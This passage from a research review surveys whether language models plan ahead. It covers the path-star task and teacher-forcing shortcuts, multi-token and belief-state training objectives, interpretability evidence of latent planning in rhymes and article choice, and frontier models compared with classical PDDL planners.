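Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs of each shape: a small transformer, a recurrent network called Mamba, and GPT-2 Large, a transformer already trained on ordinary text. On new G(5, 5) graphs, the models found the right path 19.1, 20.2 and 19.4 percent of the time. They had memorised the first steps for their training graphs, but this did not help on new ones. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports the same chance-level performance in a later replication.

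To check that the models were using the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a random neighbour of the start as the first step. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models then followed that arm to its end at least 95.9 percent of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. When the small transformer received the correct first step, it almost always completed the path, even on paths of 40 nodes, so accumulating errors were not the problem.

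They then changed the training. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-2 Large on new graphs, in percent.

| Training method | G(2, 5) | G(2, 20) | G(5, 5) | G(10, 5) | G(20, 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard next-token training | 48.9 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| First step only | 50.2 | 50.4 | 18.9 | 10.4 | 4.5 |
| Without the true prefix | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| Path written backwards | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

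Teacherless training replaces the revealed part of the answer with dummy tokens, so the model has to predict every node from the prompt alone. This removes the shortcut. GPT-2 Large learned three of the five shapes almost perfectly this way, but could not fit even its training data on the other two. The small transformer learned only G(2, 5), and Mamba learned none. Writing the path backwards keeps teacher forcing but leaves no difficult choice, because only one connection leads into each node.

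Training on the first step alone did not help, so the shortcut does not merely distract the model from that step. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the shortcut keeps the later nodes from teaching the model how to find the first one. Without the shortcut, a model that has to predict 61 from the prompt alone learns to look up the node before the goal. It can then learn to repeat the lookup to find 27, and again to find 8. Consistent with this, GPT-2 Large learned the later nodes first when it trained without the true prefix on G(5, 5).

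Feedback on each lookup makes the search much smaller. If each of the three lookups has ten candidate operations, a learner that gets feedback on each one separately has to try at most 30 candidates. If it gets feedback only on the final result, it may have to try 1,000 combinations, and that number grows exponentially with the length of the path.

### How much is due to teacher forcing

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure but disputed part of the explanation. He trained small transformers on 2 million examples with two to five arms, usually ran each experiment 11 times, and counted a run as successful if the model got at least 95 percent of paths right. Training on the first step alone also failed, even though the goal still determines the right answer, so he looked for other reasons why models fail to use the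 goal.

One reason is the order of the prompt. Frydenlund kept each arm's connections together and in order, and shuffled only the arms. He used a decoder-only transformer, in which each position can use only earlier positions, as in GPT models. It learned two-arm graphs in all 11 runs and five-arm graphs in one. When he also placed the start and goal before the graph, it succeeded in every run at every size. He trained these models with teacher forcing, and they could have used the shortcut for the later nodes, so teacher forcing does not by itself prevent a model from learning the first step.

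However, the ordered prompts make the problem much easier. The first node of an arm always appears a fixed number of tokens before its last node, so the model can find the goal in the list and jump back that distance without a chain of lookups. With shuffled connections, the decoder-only model failed in every run, wherever the goal appeared in the prompt. Frydenlund wrote a solution in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. This proved that such a model can represent a solution, so the difficulty is in learning it.

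Overfitting is another reason. With five arms there are about 5 × 10⁴¹ possible pairs of graph and goal, so a training set of 2 million examples will almost never contain the same graph with two different goals. Instead of learning to find the path, the model can memorise accidental patterns, for example that the answer starts with 8 whenever the graph contains 33 and the goal is 15. Frydenlund countered this by adding copies of each training graph with a different goal. An encoder-decoder transformer, which can read the prompt in both directions, was then trained on this data, also with teacher forcing. It learned three-arm graphs with shuffled connections in 3 of 11 runs, or 5 of 11 with two extra copies. Only a larger version learned four-arm graphs, in 1 of 10 runs, and neither version learned five-arm graphs.

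Both explanations are consistent with the idea that a first step is hard to learn when finding it takes a long chain of lookups and training gives feedback only on the result. Bachmann and Nagarajan had already noted that teacher forcing can work when only one node lies between start and goal, so that one lookup is enough. Frydenlund's experiments show that the difficulty also depends on the order of the prompt, the type of network and the variety of the data. He doubts that the difficulty extends to tasks that do not involve reconstructing a graph from shuffled connections.

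A later experiment supports the claim that the shortcut does harm. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced the star with a binary tree, where the path branches at every step and the previous node never determines the next. Next-token training had stayed at 50 percent accuracy on two-arm stars regardless of the amount of data. On trees it began to work, and accuracy improved with more data and larger models. This is probably because the last choice before the goal takes only one lookup and the choice before that takes two, so the model can again learn in stages.

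### Training objectives that look further ahead

Several proposed remedies restore those stages. One is to predict tokens in arbitrary order. By the chain rule of probability, a model can build up the probability of a five-node path r₁, …, r₅ from either end:

p(r₁, …, r₅) = p(r₁) · p(r₂ | r₁) · p(r₃ | r₁, r₂) · …
p(r₁, …, r₅) = p(r₅) · p(r₄ | r₅) · p(r₃ | r₄, r₅) · …

Both products are correct, but on a path-star graph only the first contains a hard factor. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) trains a model to fill in randomly hidden parts of a sequence from the rest, an objective that does not favour any particular order. If only 8 is missing from the example path, one lookup from 27 recovers it, but if 27 is missing too, recovering 8 takes two lookups from 61. The paper reports that this objective reliably solves the star-graph task.

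Frydenlund got more mixed results from a similar objective. His larger encoder-only model, which can use context from both directions, learned two-arm graphs in every run but five-arm graphs in only 18 percent of runs. After he added a second goal for each graph, the model learned five-arm graphs in every run. It was his most successful model on shuffled connections, but it fills in blanks instead of generating text from left to right, so the result may not carry over to decoder-only language models.

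*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) changes the training text but keeps the standard objective. Its method, Trelawney, inserts information about what comes later at an earlier point in the text. For the star graph, this information is a subgoal, a node further along the correct path, which splits one long chain of lookups into two shorter ones. In one variant, a model that generated its own subgoals could complete G(2, 10). A user can also supply the subgoal to gain some control over where the text goes. Like the backwards paths, Trelawney shows that next-token training can teach this task when the training text puts the information in a helpful order.

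Multi-token prediction changes the objective. A shared network has k output layers, or heads, and at each position they predict the next k tokens at once:

loss at position t = −(1/k) · [log p₁(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) + … + log pₖ(xₜ₊ₖ | x₁, …, xₜ)]

After "4" in the example, the first head predicts 8 and the second has to predict 27 before the model has received 8. Finding 27 takes two lookups back from the goal, one fewer than finding 8. Huang and colleagues tested this on stars with two arms and five-node paths. With 500,000 training examples, models trained to predict two tokens at a time reached 100 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for next-token training. The models still generated one token at a time, using only the first head, so the improvement came entirely from training.

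Huang and colleagues also analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on paths of three nodes, where the only hard prediction is the middle node. The second head has to predict the goal, which always appears at the same place in the prompt, and this trains the first layer to attend to that place. The second layer then learns to find the goal in the list of connections and retrieve the node before it. With next-token training alone, the first updates push the first layer's attention away from the goal and toward places in the list where the answer might be. The proof covers only this small model, in which the second head reads directly from the first layer. In the standard design, every head reads the output of the whole network. However, they found similar attention patterns in an ordinary eight-layer transformer on five-arm graphs.

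The Belief State Transformer, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses one transformer to read the beginning of a text forwards and another to read its ending backwards. Together they predict the token after the beginning and the token before the ending. This training is meant to make the forward transformer form a belief state, a compact summary of the text so far that contains everything relevant to predicting the rest. Ordinary next-token training does not guarantee this, because a transformer can look back at earlier tokens instead of summarizing them.

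Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, propose NextLat, a way to form belief states with less computation. The transformer's final layer outputs hₜ at position t. During training, a small second network predicts hₜ₊₁ from hₜ and the token xₜ₊₁. Teoh and colleagues prove that if this prediction and the ordinary next-token prediction are both perfect, hₜ must be a belief state. They trained each method on 200,000 graphs of each shape. NextLat solved close to 100 percent of problems on G(2, 10), G(5, 5) and G(7, 7). The Belief State Transformer solved the first two but began to fail on G(7, 7). Multi-token prediction did not solve all three, even though it predicted far enough ahead to include the goal.

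These results depend heavily on the amount of data. Earlier tests of the Belief State Transformer used 50 possible node labels instead of 100 and generated new graphs throughout training, which makes memorisation much harder. Teoh and colleagues say NextLat does better partly because it learns more from each example.

### Harder tasks and larger models

The remedies also help on some less artificial problems. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 90, 8, 20 and 50 make 24 through 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30 and 720 ÷ 30 = 24. In Teoh and colleagues' test, next-token training solved 33.1 percent of problems, the Belief State Transformer solved 42.3 percent, multi-token prediction with a horizon of eight solved 57.3 percent, and NextLat with the same horizon solved 58.7 percent. Most arithmetic errors were in the last equation, where models that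 had reached a dead end would write a false equation that gave the target number.

The gain from multi-token prediction varies by task. Huang and colleagues found that predicting seven tokens at a time raised accuracy on their version of Countdown from 60.3 to only 64.9 percent. On 3-SAT, where the model must choose true or false for each variable so that every logical condition holds, accuracy rose from 10.4 to 87.5 percent.

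Teoh and colleagues also trained models on random taxi routes through Manhattan. On familiar kinds of route, every model's top prediction was always a legal turn. They then gave the models new pairs of pickup and drop-off points and replaced 75 percent of the models' turns with random legal ones. The next-token model still produced a valid route 85 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the models trained with NextLat or multi-token prediction. The legal-turn test had not shown this difference in how well the models recovered from disturbances.

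The evidence is weaker at larger scale. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. Averaged over standard multiple-choice tests, next-token training scored 58.8 percent, multi-token prediction 58.7 and the best version of NextLat 59.2. These tests require little planning, so they may not detect an improvement in looking ahead, but the scores show no large general benefit. Both alternatives were also slightly worse at predicting the next token. Developers of several large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Next, use multi-token prediction, but partly because it speeds up text generation.

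The largest model Bachmann and Nagarajan tested was GPT-2 Large. They accept that a model already trained on suitable path-finding examples might solve the task, and that the failure may not extend to ordinary text. How well larger models can solve formal planning problems is a separate empirical question.

### Models that can write before they answer

The path-star task requires a model to begin its answer immediately, so the failure does not limit what models can do if they write out their reasoning first. GPT-2 Large learned to write paths backwards almost perfectly, so a model could write "15 61 27 8 4" as working and then copy it in reverse. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest training on such intermediate steps as an immediate remedy, but point out that it is unclear what the steps would be in a less structured task. A novelist may have to decide on a late revelation before writing the scenes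 that lead up to it, and the finished novel doesn't record that decision. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that next-token training on novels would produce arbitrary twists and contrived resolutions, but did not test this.

The results also do not show what training on outcomes can achieve. Bachmann and Nagarajan doubt that feedback on complete answers could teach planning to a model that cannot plan at all, because it might almost never produce a good plan to reinforce. Good answers are more common than that on the path-star task, where guessing succeeds once in every d attempts. But if the model has to answer immediately, it can learn at most which first step was correct from the reward, and training directly on that step already failed. If it can write before answering, it can earn the reward by working backwards, and training can make it do so more often, provided it sometimes does so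 already.

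## Signs of planning inside trained language models

The path-star experiments show that next-token training can fail to teach a small model to look ahead, but they don't settle whether larger models trained on ordinary text have learned to. A poet who wants a line to end on a particular word chooses the earlier words to suit it. A language model might do something similar in its activations without writing down a plan, which researchers call latent planning. This is harder to detect than planning in written reasoning, which anyone can read.

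### Finding a future word in the activations

The simplest way to look for a latent plan is with a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations at one point what the model will write later. A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to work out the later word, but not that the model planned it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the 6 from the activations at 0, because 6 always comes three places after 0. But the model only has to add 2 at each step, and needs no representation of 6 until it has written 4.

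In a less artificial example, Hanna and Ameisen tested an earlier probing study by giving models the first sentence of a children's story and asking for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe could often predict, from the activations at the end of the prompt, which of four common animals the model would choose. For Llama-3 8B, it scored 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model, the output switched to the other animal less than 10 percent of the time, and it usually didn't change at all. The text before the animal was also generic. For example, one model wrote "a small, curious fox", but "small, curious" could also describe a squirrel.

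They therefore define latent planning by what a representation causes. The model must have an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: it causes the model to write that word at least two tokens later.
- Backward planning: it causes the model to write preceding text that makes the word fit.

A model completing "The capital of Texas" may represent Austin as soon as it has read "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This meets the first condition but probably not the second, because the next word would be "is" whichever city was the capital.

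### Changing one representation at a time

To test these conditions, a researcher has to change the representation of one word and leave the rest unchanged. This is difficult because a single number in a network's activations usually helps represent many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, called features, almost all of which are zero for any given text. Ideally, each feature responds to a single concept. They label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens it makes more probable.

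Let z be the list of features for a text and z′ the same list after an experimenter has edited it. The experimenter adds

Δ = W(z′ − z)

to the model's own activations, where the matrix W translates features back into activations, and then lets the model continue. Setting a feature to zero deletes it, and multiplying it by five amplifies it. Almost any large change will disturb the output somehow, so these experiments also need controls, such as making the same edit to random features.

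In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) provided the first causal evidence of latent planning in a language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead.

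The adjective changed along with the noun, and each adjective suits its noun, so the "rabbit" representation affected both the last word and the words leading up to it. Anthropic notes that the method shows only part of what happens inside the model. Haiku's parameters are not public, so later studies used open models.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen studied five models from the open Qwen-3 family, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. In their main task, the model is given "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to write "an", because the next word will be "accountant". The planned word is only two tokens away, the shortest distance their definition of planning allows.

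The test set had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 needed "a" and 105 needed "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77 percent of the time, so Hanna and Ameisen reported recall separately for each article. Recall for "an", for example, is the share of cases needing "an" in which the model wrote it. Every model had recall above 0.8 for "a". The two smallest models always wrote "a". Recall for "an" improved steadily through the middle sizes, but only the 14B model exceeded 0.8 for "an".

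Missing knowledge does not fully explain the smaller models' failures. In a similar task, the model reads that there were five dogs and that four of them left, and has to continue with "there is 1". Even the smallest models got the number right, but they wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog". The 8B and 14B models always chose the correct verb.

To test whether the planned word caused the choice of article, Hanna and Ameisen found the features for words such as "accountant" that were active just before the article. When the model had correctly written "an", deleting these features made "an" less likely. When it had wrongly written "a", amplifying them fivefold made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", which the models tend to write by default. Amplifying random features never helped, but amplifying the planned word's features did help in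 the 4B and 8B models, so these models seem to have a weaker version of the same mechanism. They had far fewer planning features active when they failed than when they succeeded.

One possible explanation without planning is that the "accountant" feature directly raises the probability of "an", just as it does for "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested this by amplifying the feature while holding all the model's other features fixed. The effect was much smaller than when the other features could change, and amplification hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence must therefore pass through intermediate features, such as ones that specifically promote "an". Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. Hanna and Ameisen consider this much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where they found similar effects.

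The mechanism does not extend equally to all languages. In Spanish, where the model has to choose "el" or "la" to match the coming noun, recall of "la" never exceeded 0.6, and changing the few planning features found had little effect. Chinese requires a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". Swapping the planning features of one sentence for those of another produced the expected measure word in up to 52 percent of cases, though the experiment used only ten sentences.

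### Rhyming couplets in Qwen-3

Writing a couplet gives a model room to plan further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 opening lines on 43 topics and had each model write the second line. The 14B model produced a true rhyme about 60 percent of the time. For the opening "Fury burns where calm once stayed", it wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

The model's features suggest that it started the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect when a line of verse is about to end became active. They directed the model's attention back to the end of the first line, where other features represented the sound "-ayed", and the model copied that sound forward to choose the second line's last word.

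Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and amplified those for a different one. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, which they count as forward planning. The words in the middle of the second line also changed, by more than random variation in sampling would produce.

But the new words did not set up the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by removing the last word from both the original line and the altered one, then asking the model to finish each while they kept pushing it toward the new rhyme. If the altered line had been building up to that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often from that line. It produced the rhyme about equally often from both.

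The researchers did find some shorter-range preparation. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word such as "night" was active while the model was still writing "in the". When they amplified such features during ordinary stories, "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night". At best, only 10 percent of the outputs were coherent, contained the chosen word and had a lead-in adapted to it.

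### Where a model keeps the rhyme

In Haiku, the candidate rhymes were already active at the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same pattern in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They distinguish positions where a probe can decode the future rhyme from "causally active sites", where the model uses that information.

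Probes trained on 1,000 couplets could often predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break, on average eight tokens before the model wrote it. In ordinary web text, probes that looked eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the signal at the line break was not just a general property of the models. The signal also grew stronger with model size in all three model families.

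Ma and Rui tested whether the models used it by copying activations between runs on paired prompts, such as a line ending in "a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "a sudden sense of fear". They copied the activations at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they copied the activations from all layers at once.

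| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break. The other models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line, even when a probe could decode it from the line break. This fits Hanna and Ameisen's account of Qwen-3. Ma and Rui report that Maar and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in *What's the plan?* (2026), where most open models up to 30 billion parameters kept the rhyme information at the last word.

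Ma and Rui traced the transfer in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads, the components that move information between positions. When they changed only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break, the rhyme switched in 57 percent of completions. That is close to the 63 percent they got by replacing everything at the line break in the most effective layer. The same change to random sets of heads had no effect. All these results come from five pairs of prompts, so the exact rates are uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 63 percent figure is 48 to 78 percent.

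The experiment measured only whether the rhyme changed, not whether the words before it prepared for the new one. The result for Gemma-3-27B is therefore evidence of forward planning, but it doesn't show whether the model also plans backward. The models that use the last word in the prompt to produce the rhyme may not need a plan, since the prompt already contains the sound they have to match.

### Planning in computer code

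Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, developed a partly automated search for planning. A feature counts as evidence of planning only if it promotes a specific word that the model will write later. Suppressing the feature must also change the next token, change at least one token between that one and the later word, and remove the later word from the output.

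Researchers gave Gemma-2-2B the carrot line used to test Haiku, and it replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met their criteria for planning. The features for "habit" mattered only at the final word, so the model appears to have improvised the rhyme. The researchers' method could still miss a plan that the available features don't capture.

The researchers also examined 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not clearly classify the rest. In one task, the program has to sort pairs by their second element, so it must eventually include the index "1" (programmers count from zero). A feature for "1" was active when the model was about to write a comma, which makes room for the sorting rule much as "an" prepares for "accountant". When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket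 instead, and the program failed its tests.

Another of their cases is less convincing. The model wrote the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6 for a tetrahedral number, and suppressing features for the "2" made it write a different, incorrect program. But the earliest of these features was active in the first layer at the word "find", in the instruction to find the n-th tetrahedral number. Activations at a word depend only on the text up to that point, so the model had not yet read which number it had to find. The feature therefore can't have represented a plan for this formula, even though it affected the program.

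Nainani and colleagues also compared the model with its base version. The base model solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones, though the planned tasks may have been harder in other ways. It often still planned, but for the wrong token. In the tetrahedral task, it had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula, and suppressing the minus sign produced the right answer. Nainani and colleagues conclude that post-training refines planning but does not create it.

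Hanna and Ameisen's comparison also suggests that prediction alone is enough for some short plans. The base versions of Qwen-3 were slightly better than the post-trained ones at choosing "an", but much worse at choosing "is" in the counting task. However, this comparison tested only the base models' answers, not their features.

### How far ahead the information reaches

Two other studies measured what information about later text can be found in a model's activations, without testing whether the model uses that information. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) say that a model plans at a given scale if its activations contain decodable information about upcoming text at that scale. They saved the activations of Llama-3.2-3B at a break between paragraphs and used two methods to reconstruct the next paragraph. One method inserted the activations into a copy of the model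 with an otherwise blank prompt, and the copy generated text from there. The other converted the activations into a summary vector, which a separate program turned into text.

Each reconstruction was scored by its similarity to the real paragraph. A blank prompt scored 0.20, the two methods scored 0.43 and 0.55, and a prompt containing the paragraph's first five tokens scored 0.50. A model given the whole preceding text scored 0.82. The activations were thus about as useful as the paragraph's first five tokens. Reconstructing an outline of the whole document worked less well and recovered little beyond the general subject.

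In Gemma-2-9B, the next paragraph's topic became prominent only at the paragraph break. Average similarity to the next paragraph was 0.12 just before the break, 0.48 at it and 0.65 just after. But the prompts for Llama had listed the topics to cover, so its activations could carry a topic forward without the model having planned what to write about it. Pochinkov and colleagues say further study is needed to determine whether the model's output depends on these signals.

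Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoid probes, because a powerful classifier may do some of the work that researchers attribute to the model. They compress groups of activations into a limited set of codes and compute the mutual information between them:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

A is the code for the model's activations while it processes the prompt, and B is the code for its state just before it generates a later token. The mutual information between A and B is zero when the two codes are unrelated, and it grows as one becomes more informative about the other.

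In small models trained from scratch on text from an artificial grammar with mostly local rules, the information in the prompt's activations about the generated tokens fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token. It did not fall this way in models trained on a path-finding task. For paths with two intermediate nodes, the prompt's activations contained more information about the second node than the first, as one would expect if the model worked backwards from the goal. How far ahead this information extended therefore depended on the task. Training the models to predict several tokens at once made no consistent difference.

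Each graph had two correct paths and one dead end. When the model had found one correct path, its activations contained more information about the other correct path than about the dead end, by a factor of 7.6 on short paths and 1.45 on long ones with next-token training. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues interpret this as awareness of alternatives. However, a model that works backwards from the goal would come across both correct paths anyway, so the result does not show that the model compared them.

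### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between models. Given the same opening line, Haiku planned and Gemma-2-2B improvised. Size matters but can't fully explain the differences, because Gemma-3-27B stores the rhyme at the line break and the much larger Llama-3 70B does not. Ma and Rui don't know whether the architecture or the training is responsible.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model learns to plan one task at a time, starting with those that reduce its training loss the most. English text constantly requires a choice between "a" and "an", while rhyming couplets are rare, so a model with limited capacity might learn to plan for the first but not the second. They add that teacher forcing may weaken the pressure to plan, since it corrects each mistake before the next prediction. Reinforcement learning, where a model must continue from its own mistakes,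 might increase that pressure, but they did not test this.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how planning is defined. The counting model would qualify as planning under Pochinkov and colleagues' definition, which requires only that future text can be decoded. Nainani and colleagues require the words leading up to the planned word to change, and Hanna and Ameisen require them to change in a way that suits the planned word. Qwen-3's couplets meet the second definition but not the third, because those words changed but did not lead into the new rhyme any better. By the strictest definition, the clearest cases of latent planning are Haiku's couplet and the choices of "an" and "is" in the larger Qwen-3 models.

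### A goal within the text

These cases are enough to reject the claim that a model that outputs one token at a time can never choose a token for the sake of a later one. But the goal in these cases is a word in the model's own output. This is easier to reach than most goals in the outside world, because each action only adds a token to the text and the model never has to predict how anything else will respond. An agent booking a train ticket has to predict what a website will do after each click, and the site may reject its payment. Probes for an agent's map and route in a grid world come closer to this kind of task, because the goal is a place.

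The plans are also easy to disrupt. When Hanna and Ameisen forced models to continue from the wrong article, even the best ones wrote the intended word only 30 to 40 percent of the time. That could be a sensible adjustment, since "a bookkeeper" is a good substitute for "an accountant". The counting task has no such substitute, yet after the wrong verb, the 14B model and a 32B model often gave a false number that agreed with the verb. If the verb was "is", they tended to write "1" regardless of how many animals were left.

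An experimenter can also specify an end state, crudely, by amplifying a feature. In Hanna and Ameisen's story experiment, this often made the chosen word appear, but the model seldom wrote a coherent sentence leading up to it.

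## Language models on formal planning problems

A formal planning problem sets a goal in a separate world with exact rules, unlike a rhyme, which is a goal within the model's own text. A program can check whether a proposed plan reaches the goal. Specialised planning programs existed long before language models, so researchers can also compare the two on the same tasks.

### What a planning problem contains

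Classical planning assumes that only one agent acts, that it knows every relevant fact, and that each action has exactly one result. A problem consists of an initial state (the facts that are true at the start), a set of actions, and a goal condition. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

For example, a truck is in Stockholm, a parcel is in Oslo, and the goal is to get the parcel to London. There are three kinds of action.

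| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drive from x to y | The truck is at x | The truck is at y and no longer at x |
| Load at x | The truck and the parcel are at x | The parcel is in the truck and no longer at x |
| Unload at x | The parcel is in the truck, and the truck is at x | The parcel is at x and no longer in the truck |

One plan is to drive to Oslo, load the parcel, drive to London and unload it. To check a plan, a program called a validator starts from the initial state, tests the first action's preconditions, applies its effects, and moves on to the next action. Write f(s, a) for the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s, which exists only if the preconditions hold. A plan a₁, …, a_T is valid if every state

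sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

exists and the final state s_T meets the goal condition. A plan that began with loading would fail immediately, because the truck is not in Oslo. A plan that stopped after the second drive would break no rules but would leave the parcel in the truck.

Researchers usually write formal planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file defines the actions, and a task file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. A language model that receives both files in its prompt has a complete world model, so it has to work out where the actions lead but doesn't have to learn what they do.

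Finding any valid plan can be much easier than finding a shortest one. In Blocksworld, a standard test domain, the agent moves one block at a time to turn one arrangement of towers into another. It can always put every block on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up. Each block moves at most twice and each move takes two actions, so 100 blocks never need more than 400 actions. To find a shortest plan, the agent also has to work out which blocks can stay where they are or go straight to their final place.

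Classical planners find plans by search. They generate the states that each possible action leads to, estimate how far each state is from the goal, and explore the most promising ones first. One kind of estimate ignores that actions can make facts false, so a truck that has driven from Stockholm to Oslo counts as being in both cities. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) found that, across three domains, such an estimate ranked problems almost in order of their shortest plan length, with an average correlation of 0.93.

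### The claim that language models cannot plan

In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues introduced PlanBench, a set of formal planning problems for language models. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) reports that in the early results, the models' plans often looked plausible but failed validation, especially when the researchers disguised the names of actions and objects. One disguised set, Mystery Blocksworld, has the same rules as Blocksworld but uninformative names. A program that works from the rules alone would do equally well on both, so the models' worse performance on Mystery Blocksworld suggested that they depended on familiar words.

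Kambhampati and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that language models can't plan but can help with planning. They reasoned that a language model has no internal world model and so cannot produce correct plans on its own, according to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026). Kambhampati's group recommended pairing the model with an external program that checks its plans. In related experiments, plans got worse when a model criticised its own work and better when a reliable verifier did so.

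OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early reasoning model, trained to write out long working before it answers. It did much better than earlier models but was still unreliable on larger problems and on disguised ones. Its preview version correctly labelled only 27 percent of unsolvable Blocksworld problems as unsolvable.

Some later models do very well on PlanBench. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, working alone, averaged 97 percent on four PlanBench problem sets, even though two of them use disguised names. Progress has been uneven, since GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than inside the paper's own planning system. The announcement for the *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026) at ICAPS, a conference on automated planning, still describes planning as "one of the last bastions that remain standing" as language models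 change other areas of AI.

### Frontier models against classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, used considerably harder problems. They posted the study in November 2025 and later revised it to include newer models. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so the models were unlikely to have seen these tasks during training.

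Each model had one attempt per task. The prompt contained the PDDL files, a checklist of common mistakes and solved examples from two other domains. The models could reason at length before answering but could not use tools, so they could not run a planner or test a plan. A validator checked every answer. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks and the best classical planner solved 234. That lead is small for a single attempt at each task, so it is safer to say that Gemini matched the planner than that it did better. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. The tested versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are only four months apart, but GPT-5 is a reasoning model and GPT-4.1 is not. GPT-5's longer written reasoning probably accounts for much of the difference between them, though they also differ in other ways.

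The totals also hide large differences between domains. The table compares GPT-5 with LAMA, a well-established planner that solved 204 tasks overall.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | What the plan has to do | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with random names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | Rearrange towers of blocks | 28 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack | Serve sandwiches to children, some with allergies | 18 | 38 | 33 |
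| Floortile | Paint floor tiles in a pattern | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers | Coordinate vehicles exploring a planet | 34 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 21 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 15 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport | Deliver packages with several vehicles | 33 | 27 | 21 |

GPT-5 solved about as many tasks as LAMA overall because of Childsnack and Spanner, where it solved 83 to LAMA's 33. In the other six domains, LAMA solved 171 and GPT-5 solved 122. A person would do well at Spanner by always picking up all the spanners before going to the gate. A model that finds such a rule can apply it to a task of any size, while a general-purpose planner searches each task from scratch. Rovers and Sokoban offer fewer such rules, because the vehicles in Rovers have to divide the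 work and a badly placed box in Sokoban can block the way. This difference between domains would explain the results, but Corrêa and colleagues did not test that explanation.

### Disguised names

Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every name in the PDDL files with a random string, which makes no difference to a classical planner. Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell only from 245 to 231, while GPT-5's fell from 205 to 152. The total for DeepSeek R1, an older open model, fell from 157 to 93.

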